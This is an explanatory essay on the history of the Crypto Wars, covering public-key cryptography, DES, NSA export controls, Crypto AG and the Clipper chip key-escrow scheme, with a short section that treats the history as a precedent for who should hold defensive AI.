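# The Crypto Wars as a Precedent for Who Should Hold Defensive AI

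## What encryption protects and what governments tried to restrict

The Crypto Wars are a long dispute over whether private citizens and companies should have strong encryption, meaning encryption that no known attacker, including a major government, can break by computation when people use it correctly. The name refers mainly to the fight in the United States in the 1990s, but the dispute began in the 1970s and continues today. It started when academic researchers began to publish work in a field that had until then belonged mostly to armies, diplomats and intelligence agencies. Officials tried to keep strong encryption from spreading, or to let it spread only with a way in for police and intelligence services. Technology companies, cryptographers and civil liberties groups opposed them. A similar question now arises over AI systems that find and repair flaws in software, because the same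 systems can help people exploit those flaws.

### Shared keys and public keys

Encryption uses a secret value, the key, to turn a readable message, the plaintext, into ciphertext, which is unreadable without the right key. A bank uses it to hide a transfer from someone tapping the line. Related methods let the bank check that the transfer order came from the customer and that nobody altered it on the way.

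In shared-key (symmetric) encryption, the same key locks and unlocks a message, so the sender and recipient must both have it before they start. *New Directions in Cryptography* (Diffie and Hellman, 1976) described the usual practice at the time, which was to send the key ahead by private courier or registered mail. This is practical for an army or a foreign ministry but not for a large network of strangers, because each pair of users who might want to talk privately needs its own key. A network of n users has (n² − n)/2 pairs, so a thousand users need 499,500 keys and a million users need about 500 billion.

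Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, both at Stanford University, proposed replacing the single key with a pair. In public-key encryption, each user generates two keys, publishes one in a directory and keeps the other secret. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. The scheme requires that the pair be easy to generate and that the private key be infeasible to compute from the public one. The owner can also sign a message by transforming it with the private key. Anyone can check the signature with the public key, though only the owner could have produced it.

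In 1976 Diffie and Hellman acknowledged that they had no practical cipher of this kind, but they did have a method for two people who have never met to agree on a shared key while an eavesdropper listens. Suppose Alice and Bob publicly agree on a prime number, 11, and a base, 2. Alice picks a secret exponent, 3, computes 2³ = 8 and sends Bob the 8. Bob picks 4, computes 2⁴ = 16, and sends Alice the remainder after division by 11, which is 5. Alice raises 5 to her secret exponent to get 5³ = 125, which leaves a remainder of 4. Bob raises 8 to his to get 8⁴ = 4,096, which also leaves 4. Both now have the shared key, 4, without having sent it. Their results match because each is the remainder when 2 to the power 3 × 4 is divided by 11.

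The eavesdropper has seen 11, 2, 8 and 5, and has to work back to one of the exponents. This is easy with such small numbers. Diffie and Hellman calculated that with a 200-bit prime, a user needs at most 400 multiplications for each step, while the eavesdropper needs about 10³⁰ operations using the best method then known. They could not prove that no faster method existed, and recommended sizes have grown a great deal since. *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation*, an online table of minimum sizes, pairs 3,072-bit numbers with 128-bit shared keys.

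An impostor can still exploit this system by putting his own public key in the directory under Bob's name, so that Alice encrypts her message with the impostor's key. Diffie and Hellman therefore insisted on protecting the directory against tampering, although it doesn't need to be secret.

In practice, the two kinds of encryption work together, with public-key systems managing the keys for the shared-key ciphers that encrypt the data. *Minimal Key Lengths for Symmetric Ciphers to Provide Adequate Commercial Security* (Blaze, Diffie and colleagues, 1996) called public-key systems indispensable for this task. Public-key encryption also meant that two strangers no longer needed a courier, a prior meeting or an institution to issue their keys. Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015) write in *Doomed to Repeat History?* that the 1976 paper challenged both the US government's domestic monopoly on electronic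 ciphers and its ability to stop encryption from spreading abroad. Their history, published by the think tank New America, openly sides with the opponents of controls.

### Key length and the cost of an attack

A shared-key cipher is strong if there is no faster way to break it than trying keys one after another, and there are too many keys to try. Nobody can tell for certain by inspecting a cipher whether a shortcut exists, so confidence that there is none comes from years of study by people who have tried to find one. A key of k bits has 2ᵏ possible values, so each added bit doubles the work factor, the amount of computation an attacker needs.

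| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at one billion guesses a second |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10¹² | about 18 minutes |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10¹⁶ | about 2.3 years |
| 90 bits | 1.2 × 10²⁷ | about 39 billion years |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | about 10²² years |

On average, the attacker finds the key halfway through the search. A billion guesses a second was a modest rate even in the 1990s. Blaze and colleagues estimated that a custom chip testing 200 million keys a second would cost $10, so five chips could reach that rate for $50, not counting the cost of the design. Doubling the hardware halves the search time. They calculated that $10 million worth of these chips would find a 56-bit key in six minutes on average and a 40-bit key in five thousandths of a second. Attackers with less money could also break 40-bit keys. Two French graduate students had just recovered one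 from Netscape's software in a few days, using idle computers at their school.

Buying more computers does not make it practical for an attacker to guess a 128-bit key. A billion machines, each making a billion guesses a second, would still need about ten trillion years to try every key.

Blaze and colleagues found, however, that encrypting with a 128-bit key typically takes the user little more computing than encrypting with a 40-bit one. They recommended at least 90 bits for new systems, to allow for twenty years of faster computers, and *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation* now lists 128 bits as the minimum for use through 2030 and beyond. Companies sold 40-bit software abroad in the 1990s to comply with US export rules, not to save computing power. The rules generally allowed nothing stronger in mass-market products, and people came to call this weaker encryption export-grade.

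### Why the cipher need not be secret

All of this arithmetic assumes that the attacker knows how the cipher works and lacks only the key. Cryptographers call this assumption Kerckhoffs's principle. *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) defines it as the principle that a system's security must lie only in the choice of its keys, and that its designers should consider everything else, including the algorithm, public knowledge.

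In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist who taught German in Paris, listed six requirements for a military cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*. The second was that the system must not need secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without harm. French ciphers of the time relied on secret tables, codebooks and devices, which in effect confined their use to commanders-in-chief. Kerckhoffs argued that if many officers had such a system, any engagement in which one of them took part might expose it. He recalled that during Napoleon's war in Spain, a Spaniard stole the cipher of the French commander Suchet and used it to help his countrymen retake Mequinenza and Lerida. A key is easier to replace than a whole system, although Kerckhoffs warned against counting on being able to change even the key in the middle of a long campaign.

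The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened the rule to "the enemy knows the system". Diffie and Hellman applied it to commerce. They reasoned that an opponent can learn the method by studying a device, and that many businesses need a public, standard method anyway because their equipment has to work with everyone else's.

The principle makes it safe to publish a cipher, though it does not require publication. Publishing a cipher opens it to scrutiny. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), a 56-bit cipher that IBM and the US National Security Agency (NSA) developed in the 1970s, earned its reputation partly because researchers had examined it at length in the open literature. By 1996 its known weakness was its short key, and anyone could calculate how much that weakened it.

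Keeping strong encryption from someone is difficult for a government largely because it cannot ration the keys, which users generate themselves. It has to restrict the method or the products that implement it, and a good method is designed to remain secure even when published.

### In transit, on a device and end to end

Strong encryption protects data only between the point where it is encrypted and the point where it is decrypted. Encryption in transit protects data as it crosses a network. When a browser connects to a website over HTTPS, an eavesdropper sees ciphertext, but the company that runs the site can read everything it receives. Encryption on a device protects stored data, so a thief or police officer holding a locked phone cannot simply copy its contents. Apple announced in September 2014 that it would encrypt phones this way by default, and Google made a similar announcement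 a few days later.

With end-to-end encryption, only the communicating users hold the keys, so the service that carries their messages cannot read them. *Definition of End-to-end Encryption* (Knodel, 2023), an expired working draft submitted to the internet's main standards body, states that confidentiality fails if anyone can decrypt the content at an intermediate point. The ends can also be one person's own devices. Apple, for example, has offered iCloud storage both with and without end-to-end encryption for the same data. IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order* explained that under the standard setting, Apple keeps the keys to a customer's backups, photos and notes and can respond to valid legal requests for that data. Under an optional setting, Advanced Data Protection, only the customer's devices hold those keys, so Apple has nothing readable to hand over.

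End-to-end encryption leaves a good deal exposed. The service generally needs to know which accounts are exchanging messages and when, and it can see how large the messages are. Knodel noted that this metadata is often as sensitive as the content. Anyone who gets control of an unlocked phone can also read the owner's messages.

### Fifty years of dispute

In the 1970s the US government adopted DES as a standard for its own unclassified data, Diffie and Hellman published their paper, and officials were soon discussing how to respond to the growing private use of strong encryption. The open conflict began in 1993, when the White House proposed the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption chip whose keys the government would also hold. The proposal collapsed the following year, but related schemes continued. In 1996 President Clinton moved most commercial encryption off the list of munitions, and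 in September 1999 his administration announced that it would end virtually all export restrictions on retail products. Kehl and colleagues date the conflict's revival to the June 2013 disclosures about NSA surveillance and the phone encryption that Apple and Google announced the next year. FBI director James Comey responded to the phone encryption by asking Congress to require a way around it. In February 2025 Apple stopped offering Advanced Data Protection to new customers in Britain, after the government had reportedly ordered it to provide access to encrypted data. In 2026, according to TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple's encryption backdoor order*, a British tribunal made the government admit that it had served Apple with an order but did not require it to withdraw the order, and a final hearing is due in 2027.

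One of the three positions in this history is to withhold strong encryption from people the state cannot supervise, especially foreigners. The US export rules served that aim. According to Kehl and colleagues, they were meant to delay the adoption of strong encryption abroad.

Another approach is to let strong encryption spread with official access built in. The best-known form is key escrow, in which a third party holds a copy of the decryption key and releases it to officials with legal authority. The broader term, exceptional access, covers any built-in way for officials to read encrypted data without the user's cooperation. Supporters want the public to be well protected against criminals and foreign spies, but they also want officials with a warrant to still be able to read encrypted data.

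The remaining position is to let strong encryption spread without any such access. Its defenders argue that giving officials a way in creates a weakness that others may find, and harms civil liberties and trade. On this view, exceptional access and end-to-end encryption cannot coexist. Knodel accordingly classed escrow as an intentional compromise of the system, whatever its designers call it.

Governments sometimes combined limits on encryption with demands for access. For a time in the 1990s, the Clinton administration used its export controls to seek access by offering to let companies export stronger products if they agreed to retain the keys. The disagreement is also partly about facts: whether controls can slow the spread of a published method, whether outsiders exploit weaknesses built in at officials' request, and how much safety the public gains or loses when everyone has strong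 encryption.

### The parallel question for AI

Defensive AI is AI used to protect systems, for example by finding and repairing software flaws. As with encryption, the question is whether a government, a few firms or a vetted group should hold it, or whether anyone should be able to obtain, inspect and use it. Who can control a model depends largely on how its developer releases it. A served model runs on its provider's computers and customers use it over a network, so the provider can refuse a customer or withdraw access later. Someone who publishes a cipher has no such control over its use. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and anyone can download them and run the model on suitable hardware. The developer cannot recall those copies, just as Diffie and Hellman could not have recalled their paper.

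## The case for withholding strong encryption

Officials who wanted to withhold strong encryption also started from the fact that a government can later release a cipher it withheld by mistake, but cannot recall one it has published. They expected a mistaken release to be damaging because they depended on signals intelligence, the information a government gathers by intercepting other people's communications. Much of it was available only while foreigners used ciphers that American analysts could break.

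Admiral Bobby Inman, who directed the NSA from 1977 to 1981, made the case for withholding strong encryption in a January 1979 speech. NSA historian Thomas Johnson, in a since-declassified internal history, called it the first public speech by a director. Inman warned of "serious dangers to our broad national interests" if cryptologic information spread unchecked within the United States. He added that the NSA would no longer be in the business if it did not break a cipher at least occasionally. Some people complained that the government had too much power over private research in the field. *Regulating Contested Reality* (Foley, 2019) quotes Inman's reply: "my concern is that the government has too little".

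An intelligence director could not list recent successes without prompting the targeted governments to change their ciphers, so the best public examples came from the Second World War. British intelligence got its first clues to the V-weapons from German messages, and the Allies later bombed the research centre at Peenemünde. American codebreakers also read the reports that Japan's ambassador in Berlin sent home about his talks with Hitler. General George Marshall, the US Army's chief of staff, called these reports his main source on Hitler's intentions in Europe.

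The declassified record of the Cold War is harder to judge. The National Security Archive, a research group whose request led the NSA to release much of Johnson's history, highlighted his account of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. After President Kennedy announced the blockade, Soviet air defences went on extremely high alert, but Soviet offensive forces did not reach their highest state of readiness. A president who knows that has less reason to fear a first strike. But analysts can sometimes infer an alert from the volume and pattern of radio traffic without breaking any cipher.

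Johnson also wrote in the NSA history that American intelligence began giving general warnings of a Soviet move into Afghanistan in September 1979, and gave specific ones at least ten days before the December invasion. The warnings didn't stop the invasion, so they are better evidence that signals intelligence can predict a war than that it can prevent one. The NSA blacked out many of the passages that would show where the warnings came from.

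Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief counsel, extended the argument to domestic crime in his 1994 *Wired* article *Don't Worry Be Happy*. In a passage archived by Elon University, he warned that "every criminal will gain a guaranteed refuge from the police without lifting a finger". Baker was defending the Clipper chip, so his argument supports withholding only encryption that officials cannot unlock.

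### Crypto AG

When senior NSA staff drew up options for dealing with public research on cryptography in 1977, one division, G Group, wanted the agency to do nothing. According to the NSA history, G Group's staff feared that any public discussion would make other governments, especially in the Third World, aware of their weak ciphers and lead them to buy better machines.

Crypto AG is the strongest known evidence of how much intelligence those weak ciphers yielded. The Swiss company sold cipher machines to governments that did not make their own. In February 2020 the *Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF reported, from internal CIA and German accounts, that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, had secretly bought the company in 1970. They had it sell machines with weaknesses their codebreakers could exploit. More than 120 countries bought its equipment.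 In the 1980s, according to the *Post*, its machines accounted for roughly 40 percent of the foreign government messages that the NSA decoded. The United States used these weaknesses to follow Iranian communications during the hostage crisis that began in 1979, and to gather intelligence on Argentina that it passed to Britain during the Falklands War. The BND sold its share in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept the company until 2018.

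The agencies' own officers wrote the accounts behind these claims and had reason to present the operation as a triumph. The Soviet Union and China never bought the machines, so the operation revealed least about the main adversaries. Intercepted Libyan messages helped the United States assign blame for the 1986 bombing of a Berlin nightclub but did not prevent it. The customers included friendly governments, and the company's salesmen generally did not know the machines were rigged. Iran jailed one of them, Hans Bühler, for nine months in 1992 and 1993.

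The agencies also got these results by deceiving buyers. Crypto AG shows that weak foreign encryption can be very valuable to an intelligence service, but not that a government can keep foreigners on weak encryption by refusing to export the strong kind.

### The Data Encryption Standard

The NSA also had the job of protecting American communications. Under a 1976 presidential directive, the agency was to help plan the protection of private microwave links, with the long-term aim of "a reasonable expectation of privacy for all users of public telecommunications" (Federation of American Scientists, *In 1976, NSA Was Tasked to Help Secure Private Communications*, 2012). Few others had the skills for this work. Decades later, when intruders broke into Gmail accounts, Google went to the NSA for help. Landau defended that choice in *Under the Radar* (2015), arguing that no other government agency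 had the necessary expertise. Baker drew a similar conclusion about encryption policy in the 1990s, comparing leaving the NSA out to working "with both hands tied behind its back" (preserved by Elon University).

The design of DES shows what the NSA's expertise offered the public and why people distrusted it. The National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency, asked companies in 1973 and again in 1974 to propose a cipher for unclassified government data. According to the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress, IBM had already developed ciphers for cash machines and another cipher, Lucifer, with a 128-bit key. The NSA gave the leader of IBM's team a security clearance and worked with him on a modified Lucifer.

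NSA officials disagreed over whether to help. Those in favour argued that securing one's own communications mattered more in the long run than reading an enemy's. Johnson wrote in the NSA history that once the agency had decided to take part, the debate turned to limiting the damage. Some hoped that a single influential standard would drive out competing ciphers and leave the agency fewer to worry about.

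Another way to limit the damage was to shorten the key. The NSA worked with IBM to strengthen the cipher against every attack except trying all the keys, while pressing the company to cut the key from 64 bits to 48. They settled on 56. At a billion guesses a second, an attacker could try every 48-bit key in about three days, but would need about 585 years for 64 bits. Censors blacked out part of this account in one released copy of the history, but SolarSPELL, a digital library, reproduces the missing passage.

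Academic critics suspected that the NSA had forced the short key on IBM and hidden a trapdoor in the cipher. At a government workshop in 1976, most participants thought a machine to search all the keys would cost $10 million to $12 million and take two to ten years to build. They expected each full search to take six months to ten years. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978) cleared the agency of tampering. The committee found that the NSA had "convinced" IBM that a shorter key was sufficient, a milder account than the agency's own, which describes a bargain that began at 48 bits. It also noted that the NSA had recommended DES to the Federal Reserve for fund transfers.

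IBM would not publish all its design criteria, which added to the suspicion. Its reason for withholding them became clear after 1990, when the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published an attack called differential cryptanalysis.

DES scrambles a 64-bit block of data in sixteen rounds. In each round it combines half the block with part of the key and passes the result through eight lookup tables, called S-boxes, that each replace six bits with four. Someone trying to follow a message through the rounds soon loses track of it, because the input to every table depends on unknown key bits.

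Biham and Shamir, in *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems*, followed the difference between two messages. DES combines data with a key by flipping each bit of the data where the key has a 1. Suppose two inputs are 1100 and 1010, which differ in their middle two bits. If the key is 0111, they become 1011 and 1101, which still differ in the middle two bits. Any other key would preserve this difference, so the attacker knows the difference entering an S-box without knowing the key.

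The S-box then turns that difference into an output difference, and some output differences are more likely than others. Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, gives an example in which 32 possible pairs of inputs share the same difference. Of the sixteen possible output differences, eight never occur and one occurs eight times, whereas an even spread would produce each one twice. The attacker works out the most likely difference after each round, then gets the target's machine to encrypt a great many pairs of messages with a chosen difference. When a pair comes out with the predicted final difference, the attacker can infer what probably happened inside the S-boxes and start to recover the key.

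The prediction has to hold at every S-box the difference reaches, so the attacker's chances shrink as the difference reaches more of them. IBM's designers chose S-boxes in which no output difference occurs for more than eight of the 32 pairs, or one in four. They also arranged the connections between rounds so that a difference would soon reach many S-boxes. With ten S-boxes involved, the prediction holds less than once in a million tries.

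Biham and Shamir could break a version of DES with eight rounds in a few minutes on a personal computer. Breaking all sixteen rounds required the target's own machine to encrypt more than a hundred trillion messages of the attacker's choosing, which Coppersmith considered infeasible. He had helped design the S-boxes and so had a stake in defending them, but Biham and Shamir's independent work supports him, since it showed that randomly chosen S-boxes would have resisted the attack far less well.

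IBM's team knew of the attack by 1974. After discussions with the NSA, it kept the criteria secret, because publishing them would have revealed a method that worked against many other ciphers and weakened an advantage the United States had over other countries. The attack stayed unknown to the public for about sixteen years, and DES users were meanwhile protected from it. This is the best argument in this history for leaving cipher design to a central body of experts. But users could not check the experts' work, and the same experts had pushed for a key short enough to find by trying every possibility.

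### Attempts to restrain research

The NSA could influence DES because IBM and the standards bureau cooperated with it, but it had no such arrangement with university researchers. According to an internal NSA account, the agency regarded the method in Diffie and Hellman's paper as classified, even though it accepted that they had worked it out without access to secret material.

The government could restrain inventors with secrecy orders, which bar patent applicants from disclosing their inventions. In 1978 it imposed orders on George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin, and Carl Nicolai, who had invented a device for scrambling speech. A reader's comment on *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (Schneier, 2021) quoted the NSA's account of the Nicolai case. The agency's research and communications-security staff both advised against an order.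 Howard Rosenblum, a senior official, wrote that so many similar designs were public that it was "too late to try to close the door". The operations staff considered the device dangerous, and Inman sided with them to "err on the side of national security". Both inventors protested, and the government soon lifted the orders.

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which was about to hold a cryptography symposium in Ithaca, New York. He warned that the arms export regulations covered cryptographic systems and that many of the papers would need government approval before publication. Scholars hurried to get legal advice, and some wondered whether they could be arrested. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence concluded that Meyer had written as an IEEE member and that no NSA official had prompted him. Johnson wrote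 in the NSA history that Meyer "took matters into his own hands", but added that Meyer had already promoted the idea inside the agency, where it was one of several under consideration.

Inman first sought a new law, and the NSA's lawyers drafted a bill to create a board that could restrict the circulation of sensitive cryptologic material for up to five years, with penalties of five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. Congress never seriously considered it. The NSA could not rely on the existing arms regulations instead, because by 1980, as Foley recounts, the Justice Department had concluded that applying them to publications was unconstitutional.

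Inman had more success with persuasion. After he met sceptical faculty at Berkeley, the American Council on Education brought officials and academics together to negotiate. Hellman and every other member of the group except Davida accepted a system in which researchers could voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. Davida rejected any controls on academic work.

By 1982 researchers had submitted 25 papers without mishap. Johnson reported in the NSA history that reviewers asked for very few changes, most of them easy to make. The NSA even helped lift a secrecy order on one of Shamir's patent applications. The process was orderly, but it is weak evidence of what would have happened if someone had found a result the agency badly wanted to suppress, because the author could have published anyway.

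Inman later said he should have worried less about protecting the agency's collection and taken more interest in how soon the new systems would be available, as quoted in *An Early History of the Crypto Wars* (Sean, 2015), a post for the security company F-Secure.

### The export rules

Products were easier to control than papers. The United States had put encryption on its Munitions List in 1954, when nearly all the customers were armed forces, so exporters needed a licence from the State Department. Its allies kept similar lists through CoCom, a committee that coordinated Western export controls during the Cold War. The same reader of Schneier quoted the 1976 British list, which covered machines designed to ensure the secrecy of communications but exempted simple devices that ensured only their privacy.

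Supporters of the controls wanted to limit who could get the technology without destroying the American computer industry. A Pentagon official told Congress in 1982, in a hearing that Foley cites, "We just don't want the eggs to fall into the wrong hands." But foreign companies could build their own versions from the published Data Encryption Standard (DES).

The government relaxed the rules in stages as banks and software companies found more civilian uses for encryption. In 1989 it exempted products that used cryptography only for purposes such as checking a user's identity. In 1992 the NSA and the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, agreed on a faster route for mass-market software that used either of two named ciphers with 40-bit keys. Officials would review a product in seven or fifteen days and then transfer it from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which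 handled ordinary commercial goods. Companies could therefore sell some protection abroad, but the NSA could still break it by trying every possible key. Netscape, for example, made a browser edition with 128-bit keys for Americans and one with 40-bit keys for everyone else.

Lotus, an IBM subsidiary, tried to give foreign customers stronger encryption in its Notes software, which many companies and government offices used for email and shared documents. In 1996 it introduced an export edition with 64-bit keys, but the software encrypted 24 bits of each key with a public key belonging to the NSA and attached the result to the message. The NSA could recover those 24 bits with its private key and then had to search for only the other 40. Anyone else had to search for all 64, which would take nearly 17 million times as long.

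For a customer worried only about criminals or business rivals, this was an improvement on a 40-bit product, but it was much less attractive to a foreign government. In 1997 the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* reported that members of Sweden's parliament and staff at its tax agency were using Notes, and that the United States held part of the key. The arrangement also depended on the NSA keeping one private key safe, since anyone who stole it would have had the same shortcut into every customer's messages.

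When Clinton took most commercial encryption off the Munitions List in November 1996, the Commerce Department took over the licensing. Companies could now export 56-bit products if they promised to add key recovery, a way for officials to obtain the key, by the end of 1998. Even without key recovery, 56-bit messages were within the NSA's reach. *NSA response to key length report* (1996), by Blaze and colleagues, quotes the agency's estimate that a Cray supercomputer, a general-purpose machine, could search all the 56-bit keys in less than 453 days. Blaze and colleagues' own estimate, which assumed purpose-built chips, was much faster.

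Government Executive's *Keys to the Code* (1997) reported that the NSA and the FBI were still arguing publicly for limits on the strength of exported encryption. But companies complained of lost sales, foreign products were widely available, and opponents had challenged the rules in court. Around the time the 1998 deadline passed, the government dropped the key-recovery condition for 56-bit products. In January 2000, it allowed companies to export retail products with keys of any length to most of the world after a single technical review. It also let people publish encryption source code online without a review if they notified the government. Exports to countries under American embargo remained restricted, and officials still reviewed most new commercial products before export.

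## The case for strong encryption with keys held in escrow

Export rules did not restrict encryption that Americans bought at home. In 1992 AT&T announced a device that plugged in between a telephone's handset and its base and encrypted calls with DES. Officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) reports that the NSA hurriedly planned a different encryption system that would let police decrypt calls, and that the government persuaded AT&T to adopt it by promising to buy a significant quantity of the new devices. AT&T recalled the DES version. Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, soon became the new system's best-known critic.

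The Clinton administration announced the system, built around the Clipper chip, on 16 April 1993 and presented it as a compromise. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) said that earlier policies had set government against industry and privacy against law enforcement. Clipper would give Americans a cipher more powerful than many on the market and still let police carry out wiretaps. Police would gain no new powers and would still need legal authorization, normally a court order, to listen to anyone. The administration said it was not proposing to ban encryption, but it refused to say that every American had a right to an unbreakable commercial product.

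Supporters of key escrow thought wiretaps were worth protecting. In *Key Escrowing Today*, Dorothy Denning and Miles Smid called them essential for preventing and solving serious crimes, including terrorism, drug trafficking and public corruption. Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, had reviewed the escrow system's design for the government, and Smid managed the escrow programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), formerly the National Bureau of Standards.

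The appeal of the compromise depended on the alternative. Most Americans had almost no protection on their telephone calls, and police could already tap them. A Clipper telephone kept out every eavesdropper who could not get the keys. It also had a much longer key than the device AT&T had just recalled, but unlike with that device, the government held the means to unlock every call.

### How the chip worked

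Clipper encrypted calls with Skipjack, a cipher the NSA designed. Skipjack's keys were 80 bits long, compared with 56 for DES. An attacker making a billion guesses a second would need about 38 million years to try every Skipjack key, compared with about 2.3 years for DES.

The NSA kept Skipjack secret and allowed it only inside tamper-resistant chips. Denning and Smid explained that anyone who knew the cipher could have built it into a product without the escrow feature, leaving the government without keys to decrypt the communications. The administration let a few outside cryptographers, including Denning, examine Skipjack. They found no significant risk that it contained a trapdoor or that any known attack would break it, but the public could not check their findings.

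Each chip contained a serial number, a secret "unit key" of its own, and a "family key" that all the chips shared. The chip used the unit key to encrypt a copy of the separate key that encrypted conversations.

The government divided each 80-bit unit key between two escrow agents, NIST and a division of the Treasury Department. A computer produced a random 80-bit number for one agent, then made the other agent's number by flipping each bit of the unit key where the random number had a 1. With a four-bit key of 1011 and a random number of 0110, for example, the second agent would get 1101. Combining 0110 and 1101 in the same way gives back 1011. A thief who robbed one agent would have learned nothing about the key and would still have had to guess all 80 bits. If each agent had held half of the key instead, the thief would have had only 40 bits left to guess.

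Officers from both escrow agents had to be present while technicians programmed the chips in a secure room. If one officer stepped out, everyone had to leave. The officers then took the encrypted key components away on floppy disks in tamper-evident packages and put them in safes that took two people to open.

At the start of an encrypted call, the two devices agreed on a new session key. AT&T's device used the Diffie-Hellman method for this. Each chip then sent the other a 128-bit block called the Law Enforcement Access Field. The block contained the 80-bit session key, encrypted with the sending chip's unit key, along with the chip's 32-bit serial number and a 16-bit checksum that the receiving chip used to check the field. The sending chip encrypted the whole block with the family key. A chip would not decrypt anything until it had received a field that passed this check.

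### From court order to decrypted call

Suppose the police have a court order to tap a drug smuggler's telephone. They take the order to the telephone company, which routes the smuggler's calls to a monitoring centre. An agent there suspects that the calls are encrypted and passes them through a decrypt processor, a personal computer with a special circuit board. This machine holds the family key, so it can open the access field and display the serial number of the smuggler's chip. It cannot yet recover the session key, which is encrypted with the unit key.

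The investigating agent sends both escrow agents the serial number and a certificate that identifies the investigators, the legal authority for the wiretap, its duration and the particular decrypt processor they are using. A government attorney also has to confirm that the wiretap is authorized. The escrow agents must then release their components without reconsidering whether the wiretap is justified, which is a matter for the court.

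Two officers from each escrow agent remove the right disks from the safes and carry them to the monitoring centre. The decrypt processor combines the components to recover the unit key, uses it to unlock the session key, and decrypts the call. One unit key is enough to decrypt both sides of the conversation, because both devices use the same session key. When the court order expires, the police must erase the unit key and confirm to each escrow agent that they have done so.

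These rules made it hard for one corrupt official to listen to a call alone, and the logs would help investigators trace any misuse. But the unit key could unlock every call encrypted with its chip, past or future, including calls outside the dates of the court order if someone had recorded them. Only audits and the rules on erasing keys prevented such use. Denning and Smid described the system in September 1994, before the escrow agents had released a working key, and did not try to assess how well the safeguards would hold up. The government planned to replace the officers and their disks with electronic transfers, so that police could decrypt a call within two hours of certifying their request to the escrow agents.

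### Blaze's false access fields

The police could use their keys only if the chip sent a genuine access field. In 1994 Blaze found a way to send a false one. The NSA had given him a prototype card that used a more advanced version of the chip to encrypt email and files, and had agreed that he could publish whatever he found.

*Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard* (Blaze, 1994) explained that the receiving chip did not know the sender's unit key, so it could not tell whether the encrypted session key in the field was genuine. It could test only the checksum. Blaze could not calculate a valid checksum because the family key and the formula were secret. But the checksum was only 16 bits long, so a random 128-bit string had a one in 65,536 chance of passing.

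He therefore generated random strings and tried them on his own card, which tested them just as the recipient's would. Each try took about 38 milliseconds, so finding a string that passed would take an average of 65,536 tries, or about 42 minutes. With 60 cards working at once, it would take less than 45 seconds. The recipient's card would accept the false field and decrypt the message as usual. Police who opened the field would find a meaningless serial number and no usable session key.

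Blaze tried this in a simple program for encrypting stored files. The altered version worked like the approved one except for a delay of 30 to 50 minutes while it searched. He also showed that two people who had both altered their software did not need to send a field. The recipient's software could have the chip generate one and then feed it back to the chip.

Blaze's attack meant that police could no longer be sure of reading email, faxes and files encrypted with the cards. It did not suit telephone calls. Few callers would wait 42 minutes for a connection, and Denning and Smid noted that AT&T's device gave users no way to test fields and stopped waiting if a valid one did not arrive quickly. Nor did the attack help anyone read another person's messages. Skipjack was as strong as before, and users who sent a false field were arguably safer, since the government could no longer use the field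 to read their messages.

*NIST responds to LEAF-blower* (Ferguson, 1994) relayed NIST's June 1994 reply to a cryptography mailing list. NIST said the designers had understood this kind of attack from the start. Companies had at first opposed any checksum, because an error on a noisy line could corrupt the field and stop a legitimate call. They eventually accepted one on condition that the whole field took up no more than 128 bits, which left only 16 bits for the checksum after the session key and serial number. NIST added that the NSA was building extra safeguards into the production cards. One option was for a card to pause or lock after too many false fields, although Blaze warned that an attacker could then disable someone's card by sending it noise.

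NIST also argued that anyone trying to avoid a wiretap would choose a simpler method, such as using a different encryption device. This was a reasonable defence of the short checksum, but in making it NIST conceded that criminals who planned ahead could avoid Clipper. Clipper could catch only those who used whatever encryption was closest to hand, the criminals Stewart Baker had worried about, and only if it became standard equipment.

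### Why Clipper failed to spread

In February 1994 the government adopted Clipper as a voluntary standard for its own sensitive but unclassified telephone communications, including faxes and data. Kehl and colleagues called Blaze's discovery, which came three months later, the "final death blow". Blaze thought his paper might have hastened Clipper's end but that key escrow would probably have failed anyway, and the obstacles to selling the chip support his view.

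Nobody had to buy the Clipper chip, and its escrow feature did nothing for the buyer. When asked whether it would restrict other encryption if the voluntary approach failed, the White House said only that this was "a fundamental policy question" for its coming review. The administration tried to start a market through government purchases. The Attorney General was to buy several thousand devices, and under the White House's *Presidential Decision Directives* (1993), the money was to come from a Justice Department fund of forfeited assets. But AT&T remained the only company to build a full product around the system.

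AT&T's device sold for more than $1,000, and both people on a call needed one. Software was making encryption almost free, but a company could not put Skipjack into software without exposing the secret cipher. The secrecy that protected the escrow feature therefore kept the price high. The secrecy also put off cryptographers, because they could not test Skipjack as they had tested DES. The NSA published the cipher in 1998, after the government had abandoned Clipper.

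The government offered exporters easier terms for escrowed products, which they could sell to most foreign customers after an initial review. But both escrow agents were American government agencies, and the procedures allowed them to release keys for national security wiretaps as well as criminal ones. A foreign company or ministry worried about American espionage had little reason to buy an escrowed telephone.

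### From key escrow to key recovery

The administration next proposed dropping the special chip and letting private companies hold the keys. In a typical design, the sender's software generated a session key and encrypted the message with it. It then encrypted the session key twice, once for the recipient and once with the public key of a "recovery agent", and attached both copies to the message. Police with a court order could take the second copy to the agent, who would decrypt it with a private key.

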